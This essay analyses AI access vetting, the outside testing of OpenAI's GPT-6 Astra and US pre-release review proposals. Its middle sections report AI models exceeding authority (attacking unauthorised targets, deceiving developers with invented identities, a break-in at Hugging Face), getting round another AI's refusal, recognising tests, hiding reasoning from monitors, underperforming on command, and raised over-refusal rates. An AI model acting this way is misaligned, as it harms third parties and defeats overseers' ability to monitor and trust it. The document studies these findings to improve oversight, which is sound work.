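For Defense Access, an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, and declare that it uses certain security controls, such as a second step at sign-in.

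Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. An established testing firm needs one item from a short list, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year and advertise its services publicly. It must also have two certified testers and a recent contract, test report or client reference. A company's own red team must document the company's security programme and the team's experience, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

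The US government joins the review only for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic's help page does not name the government agency involved or explain what happens if the company and the government disagree. Officials may have information about front companies or foreign control that Anthropic cannot obtain. If so, their review would add more than a second Anthropic reviewer reading the same file.

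Glasswing members moved into this tier without new approval for the models they already used. This makes little difference for Apple or Microsoft, but it means some of the least restricted users did not have to pass the new application process.

An honest organisation can also fail vetting. Anthropic considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These rules may prevent serious harm, but they will also cause some false refusals that applicants cannot correct by providing more evidence.

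### What an applicant can prove

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a screenshot usually isn't enough. This avoids the mistake of the American sellers who trusted forged licences for radioactive material. But other parts of the application rely on an organisation's word that it has the required security controls, does background checks on staff and has permission for its tests. The help page doesn't mention any visit to the organisation's premises.

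Most of the evidence shows that an applicant exists and has the right skills, but it is a much weaker sign of good intentions, since a skilled criminal could also pass a certification exam or report a flaw to earn a CVE credit. The one-year rule makes it harder to set up a front company at short notice, though a patient attacker could register one in advance.

Anthropic approves the organisation behind a red team and delegates the vetting of individual members to it. If one security worker in 1,000 would misuse the model, a team of 75 would have about a 7% chance of including at least one such person, compared with 2.5% for a team of 25. The caps on users therefore reduce the risk from insiders, which Sagan worried about at nuclear sites. The sign-in rules reduce the risk that someone bypasses vetting by stealing an approved user's account.

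Refused applicants may try again after seven days, and the help page sets no limit on the number of attempts. A false refusal therefore does much less harm than the year's delay assumed in the earlier break-even example. But retries also give bad applicants more chances. If each review wrongly approved 10% of them and the errors were independent, 41% would get in within five attempts. The real figure should be lower if reviewers remember earlier applications, because they would have the same reasons to refuse. Anthropic could reduce it further by looking more closely at applicants whose story changes between attempts.

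### Access during the wait

An organisation that applies for Red Team or Specialized Access receives a lower tier while it waits, if it qualifies for one. For a Red Team applicant, this is usually Defense Access. The applicant spends less time without any new access, and Anthropic does not have to rush the harder decision.

Suppose Anthropic meets both of its targets, and a company can do 60% of its security work with Defense Access but needs Red Team Access for the rest. Without the interim grant, the company would lose 14 days of use. With the grant, it would lose the first two days and 40% of the next 12, or 6.8 days in total. A specialist testing firm that can do only 10% of its work with Defense Access would still lose 12.8 days, so the interim grant is least useful to the firms that most need Red Team Access.

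It should not add any false grants, because a bad applicant who passes the Defense Access check could have applied for that tier directly. If Anthropic misses its target review time, the applicant is not approved by default and keeps its existing access while it waits.

A tier normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems. To use the model for clients, a testing firm must first get a tier and then apply for separate approval for each service, which takes about a week.

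### Fifty attempts at each level

Anthropic tested the tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 challenges that require planning and carrying out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model made five attempts at each challenge under each set of safeguards. The baseline without safeguards comes from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

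| Safeguards | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 (8%) |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 (68%) |
| None | – | 67.6% |

The blocks clearly separate the tiers. A bad applicant who got Defense Access would still have trouble using the model for attacks like these, so a two-day check is easier to justify there. Some danger remains, because confirming that a flaw is real also helps an attacker. The 8% is imprecise. Even if the 50 trials were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, and the uncertainty is greater because the trials were repeated attempts at only 10 challenges.

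For Red Team Access, the safeguards made no measurable difference. Anthropic intends this, since these users need to simulate attacks, but protection against a bad user in this tier therefore depends mostly on vetting and later monitoring. None of the 50 trials triggered a block, so the test also gives no evidence that the remaining blocks on ransomware or physical damage work.

ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* points out that this was Anthropic's own evaluation, not an independent audit. Even if an outside auditor repeated it, it would not measure the vetting's miss rate, because every trial begins with access already granted. Measuring that rate would require covert tests like GAO's, with invented security firms applying for each tier. Neither company appears to have published any such tests.

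### Monitoring after admission

Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, people review the flags, and the company can narrow or withdraw access. This second check is useful because it relies on different evidence. An impostor with perfect papers may still be caught attacking a system that the supposed employer has no reason to test.

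But monitoring begins after the wrong person has been given access. An attack may succeed before anyone reads the flag, and an attacker who has already obtained a working exploit keeps it after losing access.

Some organisations are exempt from data retention, including participants who use the models through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service. Bedrock does not yet support human review of flags, so Anthropic admits only exempt organisations there. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, which should make monitoring more acceptable to companies that do not want to share confidential code.

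### OpenAI's version of the gate

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks for individuals. It added more tiers in April and reserved a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest tier. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this relatively broad approach with Anthropic's, which at the time gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

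In August OpenAI introduced two access tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for more advanced work, including authorised attacks (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). By late November there was in effect a third, because every Red organisation could use the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber model but needed separate approval from OpenAI for the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

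Anthropic's lowest tier includes its newest models with some blocks lifted, but OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on its newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, for users who have only Blue. Blue users who want fewer refusals therefore have to use an older model.

Individuals who want Blue need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. OpenAI checks for these before it verifies the person's identity, which avoids identity checks on people who would fail anyway. It may ask organisations about their security work and capabilities, and it weighs identity, risk, intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. OpenAI's help pages give no target time for a decision and no list of accepted evidence as detailed as Anthropic's.

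### Could the same impostor get into both?

Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* names Persona Identities as the company that checks identities for Anthropic. OpenAI's help pages on Daybreak do not name a provider. If both companies used the same provider, a forged passport that passed one company's check might also pass the other's.

The two companies' vetting criteria overlap. Both ask who the applicant is and what security work it does, and neither normally lets individuals apply for the tier that allows offensive work. Both could easily miss a dishonest employee of a real security firm, even if they used different identity providers. But they may differ in how carefully they investigate an applicant, and Anthropic brings in the US government for its highest tier. Neither company appears to have reported how often its vetting fails or which kinds of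 applicant it misses, so the published evidence does not show whether they would admit the same bad applicants.

A shared blind spot also has different consequences here, because the two companies do not form a chain. An attacker refused by one can apply to the other and needs only one approval, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. With the 10% miss rates of the earlier invented case, 19% of bad applicants would get into at least one programme if the companies' errors were independent, but 15.4% would if the errors had a correlation of 0.4.

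If an attacker needs only one strong model, independent mistakes by two companies are worse than shared ones, because an attacker refused by one company may still be approved by the other. Using different identity providers would not by itself make the public safer, since an attacker could look for the weaker one. Each company would have to lower its own miss rate, or they could tell each other about confirmed frauds. Sharing every refusal would go too far, because an honest researcher wrongly refused by one company might then lose access to both.

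### The cost of keeping defenders out

High demand has already pushed Anthropic's Red Team reviews beyond two weeks. The harm from waiting depends on whether attackers find the same flaws first. A flaw that has gone unnoticed for 27 years may well remain so for another two weeks, but that becomes less likely as attackers get better models. A refused firm may also lose business to approved competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage in the industry.

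Independent researchers face a lasting restriction, because neither company lets them apply for the tier that covers offensive testing. Some make a living from bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, and may need to show that a flaw is exploitable. Forming a one-person company would not necessarily help with Anthropic, which requires a small firm to have two certified testers if it lacks an accreditation or similar proof. The restriction is understandable, since an individual has no employer to check on them and less public history, but working alone is only a rough guide to whether someone is dangerous.

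Organisations that cannot get access can still benefit indirectly. A hospital, for instance, could hire an approved firm to test its systems with Claude and receive only the finished report or repaired code. Anthropic has also begun accepting applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. These arrangements spread some of the benefits without giving more people the power to run attacks.

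Results from users already admitted suggest that access has large benefits. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of these are rated high or critical in severity.

The partners' figures come from a survey with only 33 reports. Organisations classified their findings in different ways, and fewer than half said how many flaws they had repaired. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater, but the organisations that replied may have found more than those that did not. If so, multiplying their results would overstate the total.

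These totals also don't measure how much excluded defenders lose, because public models can find some of the same flaws. Firefox maker Mozilla's results with two models offer a better comparison. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier Opus 4.6. The Firefox versions differed and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but a gap that large suggests the stronger model helped a great deal.

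The security company VulnCheck has also questioned some of Anthropic's figures for open-source software. It noted that Anthropic had validated and reported 467 of about 23,000 candidate flaws, and reported another 1,129 without validating them. Claude had also rated flaws as more severe than human assessors did. In a later review, VulnCheck could not reconcile the entries in Anthropic's public list with its claim that 421 flaws had been fixed. VulnCheck still considered AI tools valuable for finding flaws.

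Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it. By June, open-source maintainers had received reports of 1,596 flaws and fixed 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported over 9,300 patches across the whole effort by October. For many volunteer maintainers, faster access to a model that finds more flaws may be less useful than help with repairs. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers, partly to patch flaws in widely used projects (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

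## The release of GPT-6 Astra and the outside testers of AI models

Before a company vets the users of a powerful model, it has to decide whether to release the model. OpenAI made that decision about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after its own staff and several outside organisations had tested it. One outside tester saw dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests had not shown. But the outside testers had limited time, and the decision was up to OpenAI's leadership.

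### Four weeks from warning to release

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules that require stronger safeguards for more dangerous abilities. A model gets the highest cybersecurity rating, Critical, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

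OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and promised that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model.

OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and held back one large training run until 28 August. It did this because of an accident that summer, when AI agents running on other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills.

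OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the release began two days later, only 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to follow within days.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, shows that OpenAI held back much of Astra's hacking ability. With standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a flaw is real. With the safeguards for Daybreak Blue, the tier for vetted defenders, it completed 92% of those tasks but only 3.5% of a set of more advanced hacking requests.

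These restrictions also affected honest users. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced defensive work, and OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

### Who checked Astra and who could stop it

The table lists the main checks in the system card. "Alignment" means how far a model does what its developers and users intend. A "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.

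| Checker | What it examined | Access and time | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | Alignment before wider internal use | Internal | Could block internal use |
| OpenAI's security experts | Attacks on a real browser and operating system | Internal; up to 41 hours per target before success | Evidence for the Critical rating |
| Irregular, a security company | Attacks on real products and simulated networks | Isolated from the public internet; time not stated | Outside evidence |
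| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Unauthorised attacks, sabotage and ease of monitoring | Included the model's raw reasoning; "limited" time | Outside evidence |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final model for three days, with reasoning visible for two | Outside evidence |
| SecureBio, a non-profit | Biological risks | Several versions, with and without safeguards; time not stated | Outside evidence |
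| Gray Swan, a testing company | Malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages | Version with safeguards; time not stated | Outside evidence |
| Four private firms | Jailbreaks | Interface that showed which safeguard had blocked a request; time not stated | Outside evidence |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | An internal report on the safeguards | Internal | Recommended |
| OpenAI's leadership | The report and the recommendation | Internal | Decided |

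Several outside organisations examined Astra and gave evidence to OpenAI, which decided how much weight to give it. Their checks did not form a chain in which all must approve. The American reactor committee can't block a project either, but it advises a regulator, whereas Astra's testers advised OpenAI, which was in the applicant's position.

The internal checks did stop a later model. At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. By late November, OpenAI was offering a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

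The decision on GPT-6.1 is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes reject its own product, even at a commercial cost. It is less clear why GPT-6.1 failed when Astra had passed, since AISI had seen Astra exceed its authority too. The newer model may have been worse, or OpenAI may have become stricter.

### Where the testers disagreed

OpenAI's experts and Irregular got different results on well-protected targets. The experts gave Astra source code, standard tools and up to 64 helper agents, and then only supervised. After 29 hours Astra had a working exploit for a browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the exploit to the public version in another 12 hours. It also broke the protections of an operating system within 12 hours.

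Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra failed against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The results are compatible, because the targets differed and the effort may have too. Seven failures are also weak evidence of inability, since a model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. But the developer's own staff ran the more revealing test, and somebody who had seen only Irregular's results might reasonably have doubted the Critical rating.

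An outside tester found a more worrying alignment result than OpenAI's own tests did. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking exercises and planted a tempting target that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs at the highest effort setting, while Astra never did. In another test, a second AI program refused a risky action, and Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

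AISI, a British government body, built a new test based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. It gave Astra a hard hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything outside the exercise, so no real system was at risk. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It invented identities to deceive software developers and submitted malicious code to their projects. When the instructions excluded the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

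AISI reported separately on 28 September that Astra carried out such attacks more often in simulation than earlier OpenAI models. Astra had ranked as safer than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests but ranked as more dangerous in AISI's. Both rankings could be correct for the situations they covered.

The fall in misbehaviour from a high rate to almost zero did not reassure Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The news site Transformer quoted him comparing it to "whack-a-mole", meaning that OpenAI might have fixed particular problems without changing their causes.

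OpenAI later clarified that it had created several of its tests after training ended, and that it had not trained Astra on planted targets designed to match its test. This makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to pass the tests. But the improvement did not carry over to AISI's test, even though that test came from the same general kind of incident, so Greenblatt has the stronger argument on this point.

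AISI qualified its result by noting that Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. Astra is less dangerous if it attacks only when it knows that the victims are not real. However, other companies' models had wrongly concluded during real incidents that they were in a simulation, so a model's belief that nobody will be hurt offers little protection.

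The biology test results agreed more closely. SecureBio found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI's own biology test also found that Astra was better at refusing dangerous requests, with a small rise in unnecessary refusals.

### How independent were the outsiders?

A tester's independence depends partly on money. AISI is part of a government and does not need OpenAI's business. Irregular does not say in its report who paid for its work. A company that hopes for another contract has some reason to be lenient, and Irregular thanked OpenAI for its commitment to testing. But it also reached an unfavorable conclusion, that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

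The outside testers had limited access. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning for only two of them. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. AISI could not finish testing whether Astra evades monitoring during long tasks. In AISI's long simulated hacking exercises, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing, which would make it harder for an outsider to supervise the model in ordinary use.

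Outside testers also need to be able to report what they find. AISI and Irregular both published their own accounts, although AISI's full report on the simulated attacks appeared 25 days after the release began. The system card had already included the main findings, so OpenAI did not hide the unwelcome result. But a company that summarises its testers' work can choose the context and emphasis, and separate publication lets readers check those choices.

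Some outside tests also used the same material as OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI tested Astra on 322 virology questions from SecureBio, and Astra got 55.8% right. SecureBio reported 57.8% on what appears to be the same test. The similar scores suggest that both organizations ran the test properly, but they are closer to a repeated measurement than to a second opinion, because both results would be misleading if the questions were a poor measure of danger.

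The four firms hired to find jailbreaks followed OpenAI's criteria and used an established hacking benchmark to judge how serious a jailbreak was. None found a jailbreak that met the criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that helped with writing exploits, and the company then added protections against them.

The internal search had important advantages. It could use Astra's private reasoning and the internal safety policies, and one part used about 200,000 hours of computing on a powerful AI chip. The outside firms had better access than ordinary users but less than OpenAI. If each of the four firms had a 50% chance of finding a particular jailbreak and they worked independently, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time. Firms that share an interface, a set of criteria and the same gaps in access could all miss it much more often.

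These firms had also worked with OpenAI on earlier models. That experience helps them find faults faster because they already know the rules and safeguards, but they may also have learned to look where OpenAI expects trouble. AISI's most useful contribution came from a situation it had designed itself.

### When several companies use the same tester

Testing advanced hacking skills takes rare expertise, so AI companies may turn to the same few testers. Irregular's tests of Astra included CyScenarioBench, the same ten challenges that Anthropic used to test its access tiers. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average and solved nine of the ten challenges at least once.

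A shared benchmark makes it easier to compare models from different companies, but a fault in it could mislead all of those companies. Irregular's published results do not show such a fault in CyScenarioBench.

OpenAI found a problem of this kind with ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but it may have learned about some of the flaws during training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Anyone who repeated the original benchmark would have got the same inflated score.

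A tester can also be a common cause of accidents. In one exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated computer networks. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the anti-hacking filters on OpenAI's model to measure what the model could do. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions outside the simulated networks.

AISI identified its own instructions as a possible contributing cause, because they did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. Better instructions might not have been enough. In the later simulation with Astra, a more explicit limit prevented nearly all the attacks, but two still occurred.

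The incident shows why testers need strong security. They often have to remove the safeguards that protect the public to find out how dangerous a model is. The main barrier is then the isolated environment in which the tester runs the model, and a weakness in that environment can affect every developer whose models go through the same test. SecurityBrief UK reported that AISI was tightening internet access and adding monitoring that can stop an agent while it is working. AISI was also reviewing its tests so that containment would not depend on how the model behaves.

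### Do alignment methods fail independently?

Developers combine several safety methods, an approach known as defence in depth, because they do not expect any single method to make a model safe. They hope that one will work when another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined whether this hope is justified. They took seven representative alignment methods and considered which of them each of seven failure modes would affect. A failure mode is a condition that gives a method a real chance of failing.

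For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers and training it on another model's ratings both reward answers that seem good to a judge. A model that learns to deceive judges could defeat both methods.

The analysis is conceptual, so it can identify overlaps but cannot measure them. Two methods might share a failure condition that almost never occurs, or appear different and still fail together in practice. The analysis does not give a value for φ, the correlation in the earlier formula for the joint miss rate.

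The evidence on Astra is enough to do a similar exercise for one model's tests and safeguards. The conditions in this table come from the system card.

| Condition | What it could undermine | Evidence from Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves better when it suspects a test | Alignment tests by OpenAI, Apollo and AISI | In Apollo's tests at the highest effort setting, 50.6% of samples mentioned being tested |
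| The model leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning | Monitors that read the reasoning | It could follow orders about the form or content of its reasoning in 60.9% of medium-length cases, against 16.1% for Sol |
| The model deliberately does badly | Tests of dangerous abilities, whoever runs them | When told to hide this, it evaded a monitor of its reasoning in at least 89% of cases on one test |
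| The model already knows the answers | Public benchmarks | It recalled a published flaw during ExploitBench |

Awareness of being tested is probably the most important, because it affects testers who have nothing else in common. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had little time. Adding more testers would not solve this if Astra recognised their tests too.

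OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by replaying 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. The difference remained when OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested.

But the monitor judged the models partly by their written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from Astra revealing less rather than behaving better. The figures do not show how large that effect is.

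Monitors that also see a model's actions do better. When OpenAI ordered Astra to attack the planted target, a monitor with the full record caught every successful attack, even when Astra had written no reasoning. Deliberate underperformance is much harder to catch, since a wrong answer looks the same whether or not it is intentional. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring caught almost none of it on a multiple-choice test about dangerous knowledge.

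The possibility that a model hides its abilities matters most where Astra's scores were reassuring, because both the developer and the outside testers could then rate it too low. OpenAI rated Astra below Critical for biological and chemical risks, and below High, the next level down, for the ability to improve AI systems. In OpenAI's experiments, Astra underperformed because it was told to. The experiments therefore show that it could underperform, but not that it did so during the real assessments.

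OpenAI tries to keep some safeguards from failing together. It trained Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests and separately trained the filters that check for them, to make the two safeguards' errors less correlated. This is sensible, but separately trained safeguards can still make the same mistakes, as the students' programs did.

The size of the benefit depends on a correlation that the system card does not give. In a test of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, so it missed 8.5%. Suppose that a filter behind it missed 10% of the same requests. Together they would miss 0.85% if their errors were independent, but about 4.2% if φ were 0.4. (OpenAI chose these prompts to be difficult, so neither figure estimates how often jailbreaks succeed in ordinary use.)

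Checks on accounts may be less vulnerable to the conditions in the table. OpenAI looks for patterns across a user's requests, such as repeated attempts to combine exploits, and can restrict or ban the account. These checks can catch a malicious user whose individual requests look harmless, but they give much less protection when an honest user's agent exceeds its authority.

### Embedded evaluators and levels of audit

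In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could have more time and better access than Apollo had with Astra. They could follow a model through training and inspect how the company uses it internally. A check just before release comes too late to prevent harm from that internal use. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a company's own testing, so no release decision could have stopped it.

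Being inside the company would not by itself make evaluators independent. Boeing's employees who acted for the aviation regulator knew the 737 MAX well, but some apparently faced undue pressure from the company. Outside evaluators would be safer from such pressure if somebody else paid them and OpenAI or Anthropic could not remove them for an unwelcome finding. They would also need the right to publish their findings, or at least to warn a government. Without a veto or a regulator's backing, they would still only be advising the company they were checking.

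Brundage and colleagues (2026) proposed a broader remedy in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's claims about safety and security, and would compare its practices with accepted standards. They could check more than the finished model, such as whether the monitoring that OpenAI describes covers all the work it is supposed to cover.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much checking supports an auditor's conclusion. The lowest involves an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The highest involves continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A common scale would make it harder for a company to present three days of testing as equivalent to months of investigation.

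Higher levels would need more staff and deeper access to company secrets, and that access creates a security risk. They would not necessarily delay every release by much, because continuous auditors could do most of their work while the company was still developing the model. AISI ran out of time to test how well monitors could catch Astra during long tasks. An evaluator involved from the start could have developed those tests on earlier versions and then only had to repeat them on the final one.

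## Rules for checking AI models before release

American law did not require anyone's approval before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so no outside tester could have stopped the release. During 2026 the White House, members of Congress and AI companies proposed rules for checking powerful models before release. The proposals differ on whether the checker should be able to block a model. Several would also let the company release the model if the checker is late, which could matter more than whether the checker can block it.

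### The main schemes

Under the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have hacking skills strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise agencies to require a licence or permit for a new model.

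The original plan was for 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) states that President Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was already testing models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, including some reached in May. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed making CAISI's evaluation compulsory for the most capable models.

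Also in June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that relies mainly on independent evaluators. It later gave members of Congress a draft bill, which the law firm Baker Botts describes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make NSA reviews compulsory, as MeriTalk reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for a law on 30 November. Common Dreams (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe it.

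| Scheme | Who checks | When | Can the checker block? | If the check is late | How it secures independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No | The company may go ahead | Government testers |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Before public release | No, it recommends changes | The company may release without penalty | Government testers; CAISI also certifies private assessors |
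| Anthropic's framework | An evaluator that the company engages | Regularly | An agency or court might | Too little time for the evaluator can count as a violation | No financial interest in the developer; perhaps random assignment |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Regularly | Only a federal judge can | Release continues unless a judge halts it | Registration |
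| American AI Security Act | NSA | Before release or after a substantial change; 30 days plus a possible 30 | Generally, through its recommendations | The company may release | Government testers |
| Amodei's outline | Government agencies or licensed outsiders | Before release, with risk assessments before internal training or use | The government can | None reported for tests | Licensing; evaluators inside the company |

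### Who could stop a release

The order and OpenAI's blueprint leave the decision to release a model to its developer. The blueprint would require companies to publish CAISI's findings and explain how they responded, so a company could not ignore a serious warning in private. But CAISI, like Astra's outside testers, would only advise the company that wanted to release the model.

The American AI Security Act would generally require the company to carry out the NSA's recommendations first, so the NSA could effectively block a model by recommending a safeguard nobody yet knows how to build.

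Anthropic's draft bill sets a much higher bar for stopping a model. Only the Commerce Department could seek to stop one, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The threat would have to be foreseeable, imminent, and capable of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

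Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused harm on that scale. This doesn't rule out a block, because the bill concerns future risk, but the department would have to persuade a judge without citing an earlier disaster. Court review protects companies from an arbitrary refusal, but a dangerous model could stay in use during the case. To address this, Anthropic's framework suggests that the agency could impose a temporary restriction that lapses unless a court upholds it, or the court could fast-track the case.

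The framework also includes an option that would let the agency intervene only if a company skipped a required evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little time or access, or if the company's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own view of the risk. If both the company and the evaluator wrongly passed a dangerous model after a proper review, the agency could not correct them, so it would add enforcement but no further chance of detecting the danger.

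Amodei's outline would give the government more power than his company's draft bill. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, pointed out that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it did not do what Amodei's essay described. His complaint is fair, because Anthropic's June framework treated automated research as one of four main risks, yet the draft bill left it out of the grounds for a block. Amodei has since promised to make his new outline a top priority, so Anthropic's response to a strong bill will show whether its position has changed.

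### When the checker runs out of time

A right to release after a deadline can undo much of a checker's work. Suppose an agency has ten models to review and finishes six in time. It misses 10% of the dangerous models that it reviews, and the other four models go out unchecked. If dangerous models are as likely as safe ones to get a review, the overall miss rate is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 100% = 46%

The agency's reviewers are good, but nearly half of the dangerous models still get through. Making the tests twice as accurate would barely help.

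| Situation | Dangerous models reviewed in time | Miss rate in those reviews | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 10% | 46% |
| More accurate tests | 60% | 5% | 43% |
| More staff | 90% | 10% | 19% |
| Hurried reviews of every model | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Dangerous models take longer to review | 30% | 10% | 73% |

If four in ten models go unreviewed, even a perfect evaluator could not bring the share of dangerous models missed below 40%. The agency could lower its overall miss rate by reviewing every model more quickly, provided that the quicker reviews missed less than 46% of dangerous models. It could also review the riskiest models first. If 90% of the dangerous models were among the six in ten it reviewed, the overall miss rate would fall to 19% without any new staff.

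The last row of the table is the most worrying. A model with unfamiliar abilities probably takes longer to test than a slightly improved version of an old one, just as the FDA may need until its deadline to review a drug with worrying data. A company might also gain from answering questions slowly. The rules could prevent this by starting the clock only when the agency has full access and pausing it while the company owes information.

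OpenAI's blueprint would let developers release models without penalty even if CAISI's review was late because it lacked staff or hardware. Congress could therefore weaken the check by cutting CAISI's budget, without changing the law. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA's recommendations would carry more weight than CAISI's, except for models the NSA did not review in time.

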